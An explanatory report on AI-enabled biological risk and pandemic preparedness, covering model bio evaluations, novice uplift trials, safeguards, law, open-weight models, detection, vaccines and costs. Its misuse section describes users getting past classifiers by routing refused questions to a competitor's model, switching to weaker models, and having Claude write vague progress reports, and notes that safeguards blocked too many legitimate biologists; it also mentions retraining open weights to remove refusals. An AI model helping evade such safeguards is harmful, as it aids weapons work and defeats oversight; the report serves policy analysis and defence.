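A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives detailed biological results. The two are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users.

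| Test | Design | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | The model plans two complex projects by itself; above 0.80 is notable | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Specialist questions that include images | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.22 |
| Expert ratings | Specialists rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | Biologists' median was 2; no specialist gave a 4 |
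| Team exercise | Five biologists, paired with AI specialists, have 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease | Graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists' |

The team exercise is the most informative of these tests, because it measured what people could do with the model. Three of the biologists were not specialists in plant disease, and one of their teams outscored a specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But only five teams took part, and they produced plans that nobody had to carry out.

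The expert reviewers also found serious weaknesses. The model made some errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and was too optimistic until someone challenged it. Users who knew the subject tended to catch its mistakes, while others built on them. These weaknesses offer some protection against novices, who need the most help and are least able to tell when the model is wrong, but much less against a trained team.

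Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 falls below the CB-2 threshold. It had reached the same conclusion about an earlier model, Mythos 5, but called that a "much less clear judgment" than before and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique, recommends more tests with human participants, new tests designed with third parties, and independent risk assessments. These recommendations are reasonable because the company that decides whether a model is too dangerous also earns money from selling it.

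### Trials with novices

A model's high score on a virology test doesn't show that it would help a beginner at a laboratory bench. Chan and colleagues review the trials that have tried to measure this kind of help. Early trials found little benefit. OpenAI gave biological planning questions to 100 people and found at most a slight, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 over the internet alone. RAND asked teams to plan attacks on paper and found no significant difference in quality between plans made with and without AI.

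The largest laboratory trial, in 2025, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet on harmless tasks resembling steps in virus research. AI did not significantly improve their chance of completing the tasks, though it helped somewhat with intermediate steps. Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core set of tasks. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. When its organisers pooled all the tasks, their estimates of AI's effect ranged from reducing success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

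In contrast to the laboratory trial, a 2026 study of biological tasks done entirely at a computer found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Together, the trials suggest that AI helps much more with knowledge than with skilled handwork. Some researchers argue that the need for hands-on skill is overstated. The laboratory trial also used mid-2025 models, which are now well behind the best available, so it is weak evidence that current models are safe.

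### What specialists expected

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, specialists estimated a baseline risk of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI were to match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of those surveyed did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but a model released in April 2025 had already done it.

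The specialists also estimated that mandatory screening of DNA orders and strong protections on AI models would lower the annual risk from 1.5% to 0.4%. Such epidemics could kill far more than 100,000 people, but even at that toll, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would mean about 1,200 additional deaths a year on average, and the safeguards would prevent about 1,100 of them.

These numbers are opinions, because AI has never helped to cause an epidemic. The laboratory trial gives reason to doubt the size of the increase. It used models of about the same generation as the one that passed the test and found no clear benefit to novices. The specialists may have read too much into a test score, or AI may help people with some training more than it helps beginners, a possibility the trial did not examine.

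### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude used it for research that might support biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the countries and institutions. It said the users were working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm.

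In one case, the classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made chikungunya, a painful disease spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible. The request came through an unauthorised service with dozens of customers, which used a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

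In another case, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using two weaker ones, which Anthropic thinks provided mainly clerical help. A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

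The last two cases involved toxins and venoms, mostly with medical aims. One user told Claude to describe the agents vaguely in official progress reports. The classifiers let most of this work through because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe.

The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic's statements "cannot be verified", which is largely true of these cases. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling the cases "an incredibly nuanced situation". When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

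The cases are poor evidence of weapons programmes but better evidence about the limits of safeguards. A classifier cannot reliably detect the purpose behind a question, because the same experiment may lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Deciding how much to block therefore means weighing the risk of helping the wrong people against the risk of obstructing medicine. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because too many legitimate users were running into them, but kept virology and toxicology off limits.

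Anthropic checks the user as well as the question. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, while everybody else gets Fable. Like the select agent programme's background checks, this vetting may not stop a trusted insider.

### Are chatbots the right target?

Some biologists think the danger is exaggerated. Jason Kaelber, who uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses move between species, describes their view in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026). They argue that designing a virus is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best people can do, and that attackers would still need more expertise than they could assemble. Kaelber counts Claus Wilke, a biologist with experience of both AI and synthetic virus design, among those who dismiss the threat.

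Kaelber thinks such dismissals encourage complacency but also rejects predictions that AI will invent a virus that ends civilisation. In Kaelber's view, AI already lets moderately skilled people change existing viruses in dangerous ways, but it can't invent new ones from nothing, and attackers still need physical supplies. Specialised tools matter most. In 2022 perhaps one in a thousand proteins designed to attach to a target actually did so, and by 2025 about half did. A small team can test a handful of designs but not thousands, so the team needed for such work is getting smaller.

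If Kaelber is right, stricter limits on chatbots will do less against biological attacks than against cyberattacks, and governments should concentrate on defending people against pandemics of known viruses and add a few measures specific to AI. An essay in Lawfare reaches a similar conclusion about models that design proteins. It argues that restricting them would slow development of the drugs needed to respond to an attack, and favours faster manufacturing and emergency approvals.

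This is a strong case for preparedness but a weaker case against safeguards on general models. General models can now operate specialised ones, so a safeguard on a general model can also restrict what its users do with a specialised one. Chan and colleagues note that Claude has designed new proteins by itself, and that laboratory tests confirmed they worked.

Other people think that proof of harm will come only after the harm has happened. Saunter (2025), in *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics*, wants mandatory DNA screening, tougher tests of AI models and broader pandemic preparation without delay. The argument is persuasive for measures that companies can easily undo. If Wilke is right, Anthropic's classifiers waste some money and annoy some biologists, but the company can loosen them, as it did in August. Without classifiers, the evidence that Wilke is wrong might be an epidemic.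 The argument would not justify closing down biological AI altogether, because that would delay treatments for diseases that kill people every year.

### What the law requires

Three laws now build on company frameworks, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. The California law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The New York law, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting.

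Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce severe risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't. A voluntary code of practice lists biological weapons among the risks that signatories must examine.

California and New York leave the most important choices to AI companies. Neither state specifies what level of biological capability is too dangerous or which safeguards a model needs once it reaches that level. California's law makes it harder for a company to break its commitments secretly, but the company may still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

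The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) points out that no federal framework requires developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model.

Most specialised biological models fall outside the state laws too. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Evo 2, a leading model for designing DNA, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴, about a fiftieth of that. Computing power is a convenient measure for regulators, but a small model trained on data about viruses may be more dangerous than a much larger one trained on general text.

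### Models that nobody can recall

All the safeguards described so far depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Users of Claude send their questions to computers that Anthropic controls, so Anthropic can add a classifier, ban an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines, where no company sees their questions, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. If somebody later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, the developer can't recall the copies.

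Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives only partial protection. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans and related organisms. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the published model further. They also cite a survey of 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Its organisers examined the leading tools closely and found that 61.5% of those they considered potentially dangerous were fully open.

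Scientists can inspect and adapt an open model, hospitals can use one without sending patients' data to a company, and poorer countries don't have to depend on a foreign supplier. For most biological models, these benefits probably outweigh the danger. A model that could substantially help someone cause an epidemic is different, because its developer cannot undo the release.

Developers can at least test a model's worst-case risks before they release it. In August 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology. It found that even this version did not reach the High threshold, and went ahead with the release. This is the right kind of test because it measures how dangerous an attacker could make the model. But it can't account for better training methods that people discover later, and California and New York law does not forbid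 releasing a model that fails it.

Open models also limit what safeguards on closed ones can achieve. Saunter found weaker protections on leading Chinese models than on American ones. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have copied abilities from Claude by training their own models on huge numbers of its answers, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to those models. If an open model reaches a dangerous level a year after a closed one, the closed model's safeguards have delayed attackers by about a year. Governments could use that time to strengthen defences that don't depend on which model an attacker uses, such as the DNA screening law that the heads of leading AI companies support.

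A developer could reduce the risk by first offering a new model only through its own computers, watching how people use it, and publishing the weights later if nothing alarming turned up. A delay of several months would set researchers back somewhat, but the developer could still reverse its decision as it learned more. Companies that compete by releasing open models quickly have little reason to wait unless a government requires all of them to.

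## Preparing for a pathogen nobody has identified

DNA screening, research bans and safeguards on AI models block particular routes to a dangerous pathogen. They do nothing about a virus that evolves in a bat, and little about an attacker who gets past them. After the anthrax letters, the US government prepared mainly for agents it could name, and those preparations were almost no help against COVID-19. Governments can instead prepare without guessing the threat. They can prepare to detect a new pathogen early, make a vaccine quickly, stop people from breathing the pathogen in, and keep food, power and water flowing during the outbreak.

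### Why early detection is worth so much

If infections double every four days, they double five times in 20 days, a 32-fold increase. Officials who discover the outbreak 20 days earlier might therefore start with 100 cases instead of 3,200. A city's health department might be able to trace and isolate the contacts of 100 people, but 3,200 would overwhelm most cities.

The calculation assumes a constant growth rate, which is reasonable in the first weeks, when hardly anyone is immune or has changed their behaviour. It also assumes that officials respond as promptly to an early signal as to a late one, which is doubtful. In 2020 many governments did little for weeks after WHO declared an emergency. The benefit also depends on how fast the disease spreads. Twenty days' warning would mean about a sixth as many cases if infections doubled every eight days, and about a thousandth as many if they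 doubled every two.

By the same arithmetic, even a vaccine ready in 100 days would arrive too late for many people unless something slowed the disease in the meantime. If infections doubled every four days, they would double 25 times in that period, and a single case would become about 34 million.

### Looking for everything at once

An ordinary laboratory test looks for one pathogen or a short list, so a test for influenza misses a new coronavirus. Pathogen-agnostic detection avoids this by reading the genetic material of everything in a sample, a method called metagenomic sequencing. Software then compares the sequences with databases of known organisms. It can flag a relative of a known pathogen, signs of genetic engineering, or an unfamiliar sequence that is suspicious because it keeps becoming more common.

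Wastewater is convenient to sample because one treatment plant can serve a million people, including those who feel well or never see a doctor. In 2022, sewage samples showed that poliovirus was spreading in London, and health officials offered extra vaccine doses to children aged one to nine before doctors had found anyone paralysed. But the laboratories were looking for polio, and an unknown virus is harder to spot because nearly all the genetic material in sewage comes from harmless bacteria and other microbes.

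Spending more on sequencing can reveal a new virus earlier, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that when 1% of a city has recently caught the virus, one in ten million fragments in the sewage comes from it. If analysts need 100 such fragments to be confident, they must read a billion fragments in total. To detect the virus when only 0.1% of the city has caught it, they must read ten billion. If infections double every four days, this tenfold increase in sequencing gives about 13 days' extra warning, and a further 13 days would require another tenfold increase.

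Combining several kinds of sample therefore makes more sense than endlessly expanding one. Nasal swabs contain proportionally more respiratory virus than sewage but cover far fewer people. The CDC already collects swabs from arriving air travellers who volunteer.

The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a plan for American biodefence published in August 2026, proposes a nationwide monitoring system built on wastewater and metagenomic sequencing. Legislation would specify how much of the country it must cover and how quickly it must detect a threat. A Biological Early Warning Trust Fund would pay for the system over several years and release extra money automatically in an emergency. Multi-year funding is sensible for a system that will usually find nothing, and automatic release would shorten the delay between a signal and a response.

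False alarms would still be a problem, as they were for BioWatch. Sequencing lets analysts sample again and see whether the suspicious sequence is becoming more common, but a real outbreak would double every four days while they checked.

### Vaccines for whole virus families

About 25 known families of viruses infect people. Members of a family resemble one another, so researchers can choose a representative virus, work out which of its proteins a vaccine should contain, and test that vaccine for safety and dose. If a relative later causes an outbreak, they substitute its version of the protein and keep most of the design. Earlier work on MERS gave the developers of COVID-19 vaccines this kind of head start.

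Even so, 326 days passed between the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genome and Britain's emergency authorisation of the first fully tested vaccine. The 100 Days Mission, which Britain launched while chairing the G7 in 2021, aims to have a vaccine, an approved rapid test and a first treatment within 100 days of the declaration of a pandemic threat. The vaccine only has to be authorised and ready for mass production by then, so most people would get it later. CEPI's *100 Days Mission* estimates that meeting the target for COVID-19 would have prevented nearly 800 million infections by the end of 2021 in lower-middle-income countries alone.

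Designing a vaccine can take only days, so most of the time saved has to come from faster trials and manufacturing. Regulators could decide sooner if they accepted a measured immune response as evidence of protection, instead of waiting until enough people in a trial fell ill. But researchers must first establish which response predicts protection. According to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), few such markers are widely accepted, and no new ones gained acceptance in the past year.

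### The mission's own scorecard

The Secretariat is a temporary body that tracks the mission and is due to close in March 2027. Its fifth report, from January 2026, concludes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". The table compares the fifth report with the fourth, as described in Health Policy Watch's *World is Unprepared for Next Global Pandemic*.

| Progress on priority diseases | Fourth report, January 2025 | Fifth report, January 2026 |
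|---|---|---|
| New tests approved | 6 | 0 |
| New treatments approved | 1, for Ebola | 2, both for COVID-19 |
| New vaccines approved | 0 | 1, for chikungunya |
| Treatments entering first human trials | 2 | 3 |
| Vaccines entering first human trials | 7 | 10 |
| Vaccines entering final-stage trials | 1 | 1, for mpox |

Four of the ten vaccines in early trials are for COVID-19, so the increase in these trials is less impressive than it looks. Few vaccines reach final-stage trials because developers usually need an outbreak to show that a vaccine works. The position has worsened for some pathogen families. None of the three experimental treatments for MERS is still in active development, although coronaviruses have caused three serious outbreaks since 2002.

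Research funding still follows outbreaks. In the 2024 financial year, funding for the priority diseases other than COVID-19 fell by 29%, excluding two diseases new to the scorecard. Spending on H5N1 bird flu was about $50 million, similar to the amounts for SARS and MERS before COVID-19, even though H5N1 was spreading in American cattle. Funding for technologies that could be used against many diseases rose by 21%, but the US government was the largest funder of that work and of research on ten of the 13 diseases, so the whole effort depended heavily on its decisions.

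In August 2025 BARDA, the agency that had helped pay for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, cancelled 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for a viral protein, and manufacturers can switch a production line to a new virus largely by changing those instructions. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. Their protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months, but their protection against severe illness lasted longer. Their main advantage against an unknown pathogen is speed. Other technologies may work better against some viruses, which is a reason to fund several, but the cancellations reduced the number of options being funded.

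Britain, France and Germany also cut global health spending, partly to pay for defence. One response is to treat pandemic preparedness as a defence matter. The Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) introduces a study produced with CEPI and RAND Europe on how military and health agencies could work together on the 100-day goal.

### Masks and clean air

Protective equipment and clean indoor air work against any pathogen that people breathe in, including one nobody has identified, and they can work from the first day. Suppose each infected person infects two others four days later, and half of those infections happen in offices, schools and other shared rooms. If ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light remove two thirds of the virus from the air in those rooms, and infections there fall in proportion, each person infects 1.33 others on average. After 100 days, the latest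 round of infections stemming from one case is about 1,300 people instead of 34 million. A vaccine that arrived then could still prevent most of the epidemic.

Ultraviolet air disinfection has had mixed results in real buildings. In 1937 William and Mildred Wells began installing ultraviolet lamps in schools in and around Philadelphia. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13% of susceptible children in classrooms with lamps caught the disease, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. Later trials elsewhere found little benefit, probably because children infected each other on buses and at home. Air cleaning therefore has to cover many of the places where people meet. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for how much clean air a room needs to limit infection, but it is voluntary.

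Cleaner air also reduces colds and ordinary influenza, so people would see some benefit every winter. That may make cleaner air easier to defend in a budget than a stockpile, since voters give politicians little credit for preparedness they never notice.

A well-fitted respirator, a mask that seals against the face, protects its wearer wherever they go. In March 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million disposable N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters would make that gap easier to close. If 50 million essential workers each needed one disposable mask a day for 180 days, they would use nine billion. Buying each worker a $40 reusable respirator would cost $2 billion, or $200 million a year if the respirators lasted ten years, plus filters and fitting.

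Such equipment has to exist before the outbreak. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI could improve attackers' abilities much faster than anyone can build physical defences. Their argument supports starting early even if the threat is some years off.

### Keeping food, power and water running

A pandemic could kill people who never caught the disease if it stopped the services they depend on. COVID-19 killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected, and most essential workers kept going to work. They might stay at home during an outbreak of a disease that killed one in three. Failures would also spread between services, because water treatment needs electricity, power stations need fuel and spare parts, and the people who run both need food.

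In 2020 companies and officials mostly improvised. Covid-19 outbreaks closed so many American meat plants that by late April cattle and pig slaughter was roughly 40% below the previous year's level. New York's grid operator did better, moving 37 volunteers into living quarters at its control centres so that an outbreak could not stop them from balancing the state's electricity supply.

A government can plan for this by identifying the fairly small number of workers whose absence would stop a service, and giving them respirators and first access to tests and vaccines. Utilities can train spare crews who never meet the regular ones, and store water-treatment chemicals and parts. Switzerland requires companies to hold several months' supply of staple foods. These measures would also help in a war or a long blackout.

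Continuity planning gets little attention, although it may determine whether a society can recover from a catastrophe. None of the Belfer Center's main recommendations is about food, power or water.

### American biodefence, cut and partly rebuilt

About 30 White House staff were working on biosecurity when the Biden administration ended. President Trump cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. His administration also closed the White House's pandemic preparedness office, then reopened it in spring 2026 after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By August, officials were planning a new initiative on biological threats from AI.

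The Pentagon also presented a framework for deterring biological weapons in March, which DVIDS's *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* describes as groundwork for an updated review of military biodefence. 80,000 Hours puts total American biodefence spending at $27 billion in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2019, an increase of perhaps a quarter after inflation. But it is hard to tell from the total whether the money goes to measures that would work against a new pathogen. At a workshop held by CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, many experts thought the country was more vulnerable to biological threats than ever.

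The Belfer Center's plan goes further than anything the administration has announced. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who was President Biden's homeland security adviser, led the work. "Deterrence by resilience" means making a country so quick to detect, trace and contain an attack that an enemy sees little to gain from one. Besides the monitoring system, the plan includes:

- a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories that the government could call on in an emergency, modelled on the scheme under which airlines lend aircraft to the military
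- hospitals with clinical trial contracts already in place
- prototype vaccines for priority virus families
- a permanent capability to work out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from

Resilience might well deter a government that wanted a military advantage, especially if investigators could trace the attack. It is much less likely to deter a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible, and it can't prevent a virus from spreading naturally from bats to people. The plan doesn't depend on deterrence, because nearly all of these measures would reduce the harm from an outbreak whatever its cause. The harder problem is that Congress would have to fund them year after year.

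### What spare vaccine capacity is worth

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimates the return on building vaccine factories before they are needed. The proposed programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, and would create enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months. The paper finds that, after subtracting the programme's costs, building in advance is better by more than $500 billion than waiting for a pandemic and then building as fast as possible.

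Records of epidemics since 1600 provide the ratio of large epidemics to small ones, and the last 20 years of the data provide the overall frequency. Together these imply about a 1% chance each year of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19. In this analysis, each death counts as a loss of $1.3 million, a global average based on what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying.

To estimate lost output, the economists fitted a curve to five epidemics, from Zika to the 1918 influenza. If i is the number of deaths per 1,000 people in a year, the percentage of global income lost that year is 2.09 × i^0.46. A pandemic ten times as deadly therefore costs about 2.9 times as much in output. They added the future earnings that children lose when schools close, and discounted future losses by 4% a year. The expected loss comes to $712 billion a year, 73% of it from deaths.

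The curve is fitted to only five epidemics, and the economists had to assume the death toll for two of them. But by a rough calculation, the programme would still be worthwhile if its benefits had been overestimated threefold. At a 4% discount rate, $5 billion a year for ever is worth $125 billion today, which brings the programme's total cost to at most about $185 billion.

The estimate is also cautious, because it assumes that no pandemic will be worse than the highest estimates for 1918. Removing that limit roughly doubles the expected annual loss, to about $1.5 trillion. Since the main result leaves out the worst events, someone who dismisses the risk of engineered pandemics can still accept it.

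Companies won't build this capacity by themselves because vaccine prices reflect little of its value to society. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while in early 2021 the capacity to make one more course a year was worth about $5,800 to society. Manufacturers are already closing mRNA plants. Glennerster and colleagues suggest paying them to keep plants ready and letting them make other vaccines there between pandemics. Countries don't need to wait for others to spend first, though they may hope to benefit if others do. A programme covering only the United States would still bring a gain of $61 billion, or $183 per person.

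### More than one catastrophe to pay for

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a government can make a mistake by applying the same method to nuclear terrorism, climate change and every other danger, and paying for each programme whose benefits exceed its costs.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each will halve people's consumption. Preventing either costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. Under a standard assumption about how much more a dollar matters to poorer people, society would pay up to 40% to prevent one of them, so each programme is worth its cost on its own. But the best choice is to prevent only one, because welfare is −5 if society prevents neither, −4.62 if it prevents one and −4.73 if it prevents both. After giving up 35% of what they have, people can less easily afford to give up another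 35%, and preventing the first catastrophe has already made the future less bleak.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to seven real dangers, stressing that their figures are rough. They assume that a "mega-virus" strikes about once in 50 years and does as much harm as losing a sixth of consumption, and that preventing it would require a permanent 2% tax. The best combination of dangers to prevent includes the virus whether people are moderately or strongly averse to risk. It includes bioterrorism only in the moderate case, although the benefits of preventing bioterrorism exceed the costs in both.

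This result does little to weaken the case for vaccine capacity. Martin and Pindyck note that the ordinary test works for a few projects that are small compared with the economy, and $60 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual income. Their result matters more for somebody who wants to spend several per cent of income on each of many dangers. It also favours measures that address more than one danger. Bioterrorism may not justify a separate programme, but a vaccine factory built for natural pandemics would provide some protection against it.

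### When preparation might fail

HIV shows how a disease can escape both early detection and vaccines. It had been spreading among people for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981, because those infected usually feel well for years. More than 40 years later there is still no vaccine, despite extensive research, though drugs now keep most treated patients healthy. Routine sequencing might have revealed the virus much earlier, but the goal of having a vaccine within 100 days would not have been met. Clean air and masks would not have helped, since HIV doesn't spread through the air.

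If a pathogen spread as quietly as HIV and as easily as influenza, most of the world might catch it before people fell ill, and slowing its spread would then achieve little. Preparation might also fail against mirror bacteria, because nobody could protect every field and wild animal from them. Preventing the creation of such agents is much more valuable than preparing for them, and the best remaining preparation is probably to secure supplies of food, power and water.

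### Rankings and exercises

It is also hard to know whether a country is prepared. In October 2019, weeks before COVID-19 appeared, the first Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics. The approximate death rates below are based on countries' own reports, which missed some deaths.

| Country | Rank in 2019 | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million by the end of 2021 |
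|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2,500 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | More than 2,000 |
| Australia | 4 | 90 |
| Thailand | 6 | 300 |
| South Korea | 9 | 110 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 10 |
| Vietnam | 50 | 330 |

The two countries at the top of the table did far worse than the others. In a 2022 Lancet study, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and COVID-19 outcomes, but countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

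In a later analysis, published in 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, including one of the index's creators, adjusted for under-reported deaths and the age of each population. They found that countries with higher scores did tend to have lower excess mortality, though the United States was still a striking exception. The index may therefore measure useful things, such as laboratories and trained staff, but not whether leaders will use them or the public will cooperate. New Zealand also had the advantage of being an island nation with time to close its border.

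Exercises have been better at finding weaknesses than at predicting how governments would perform. In 2016 a British exercise called Cygnus found that the country could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. In 2019 an American exercise, Crimson Contagion, revealed confusion about which agency was in charge and shortages of protective equipment. The confusion and shortages recurred in 2020 because officials had not fixed them in time. Both exercises simulated an influenza pandemic, so they did little to make planners consider how they would handle a virus with no existing vaccine or drugs.

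More rankings have followed, including a 2026 index for Africa that shows great progress but substantial gaps, according to the Pandora Report (2026). Timed tests would be more informative than scores. A government could add a harmless genetic marker to a city's sewage without warning the laboratories, and count the days until somebody reported it. It could ask a manufacturer to produce a trial batch of vaccine against a virus chosen that morning, or a power company to run its grid for a week with half its operators. The Secretariat says the systems for starting a rapid response are still "under-tested", five years after governments set the 100-day goal.
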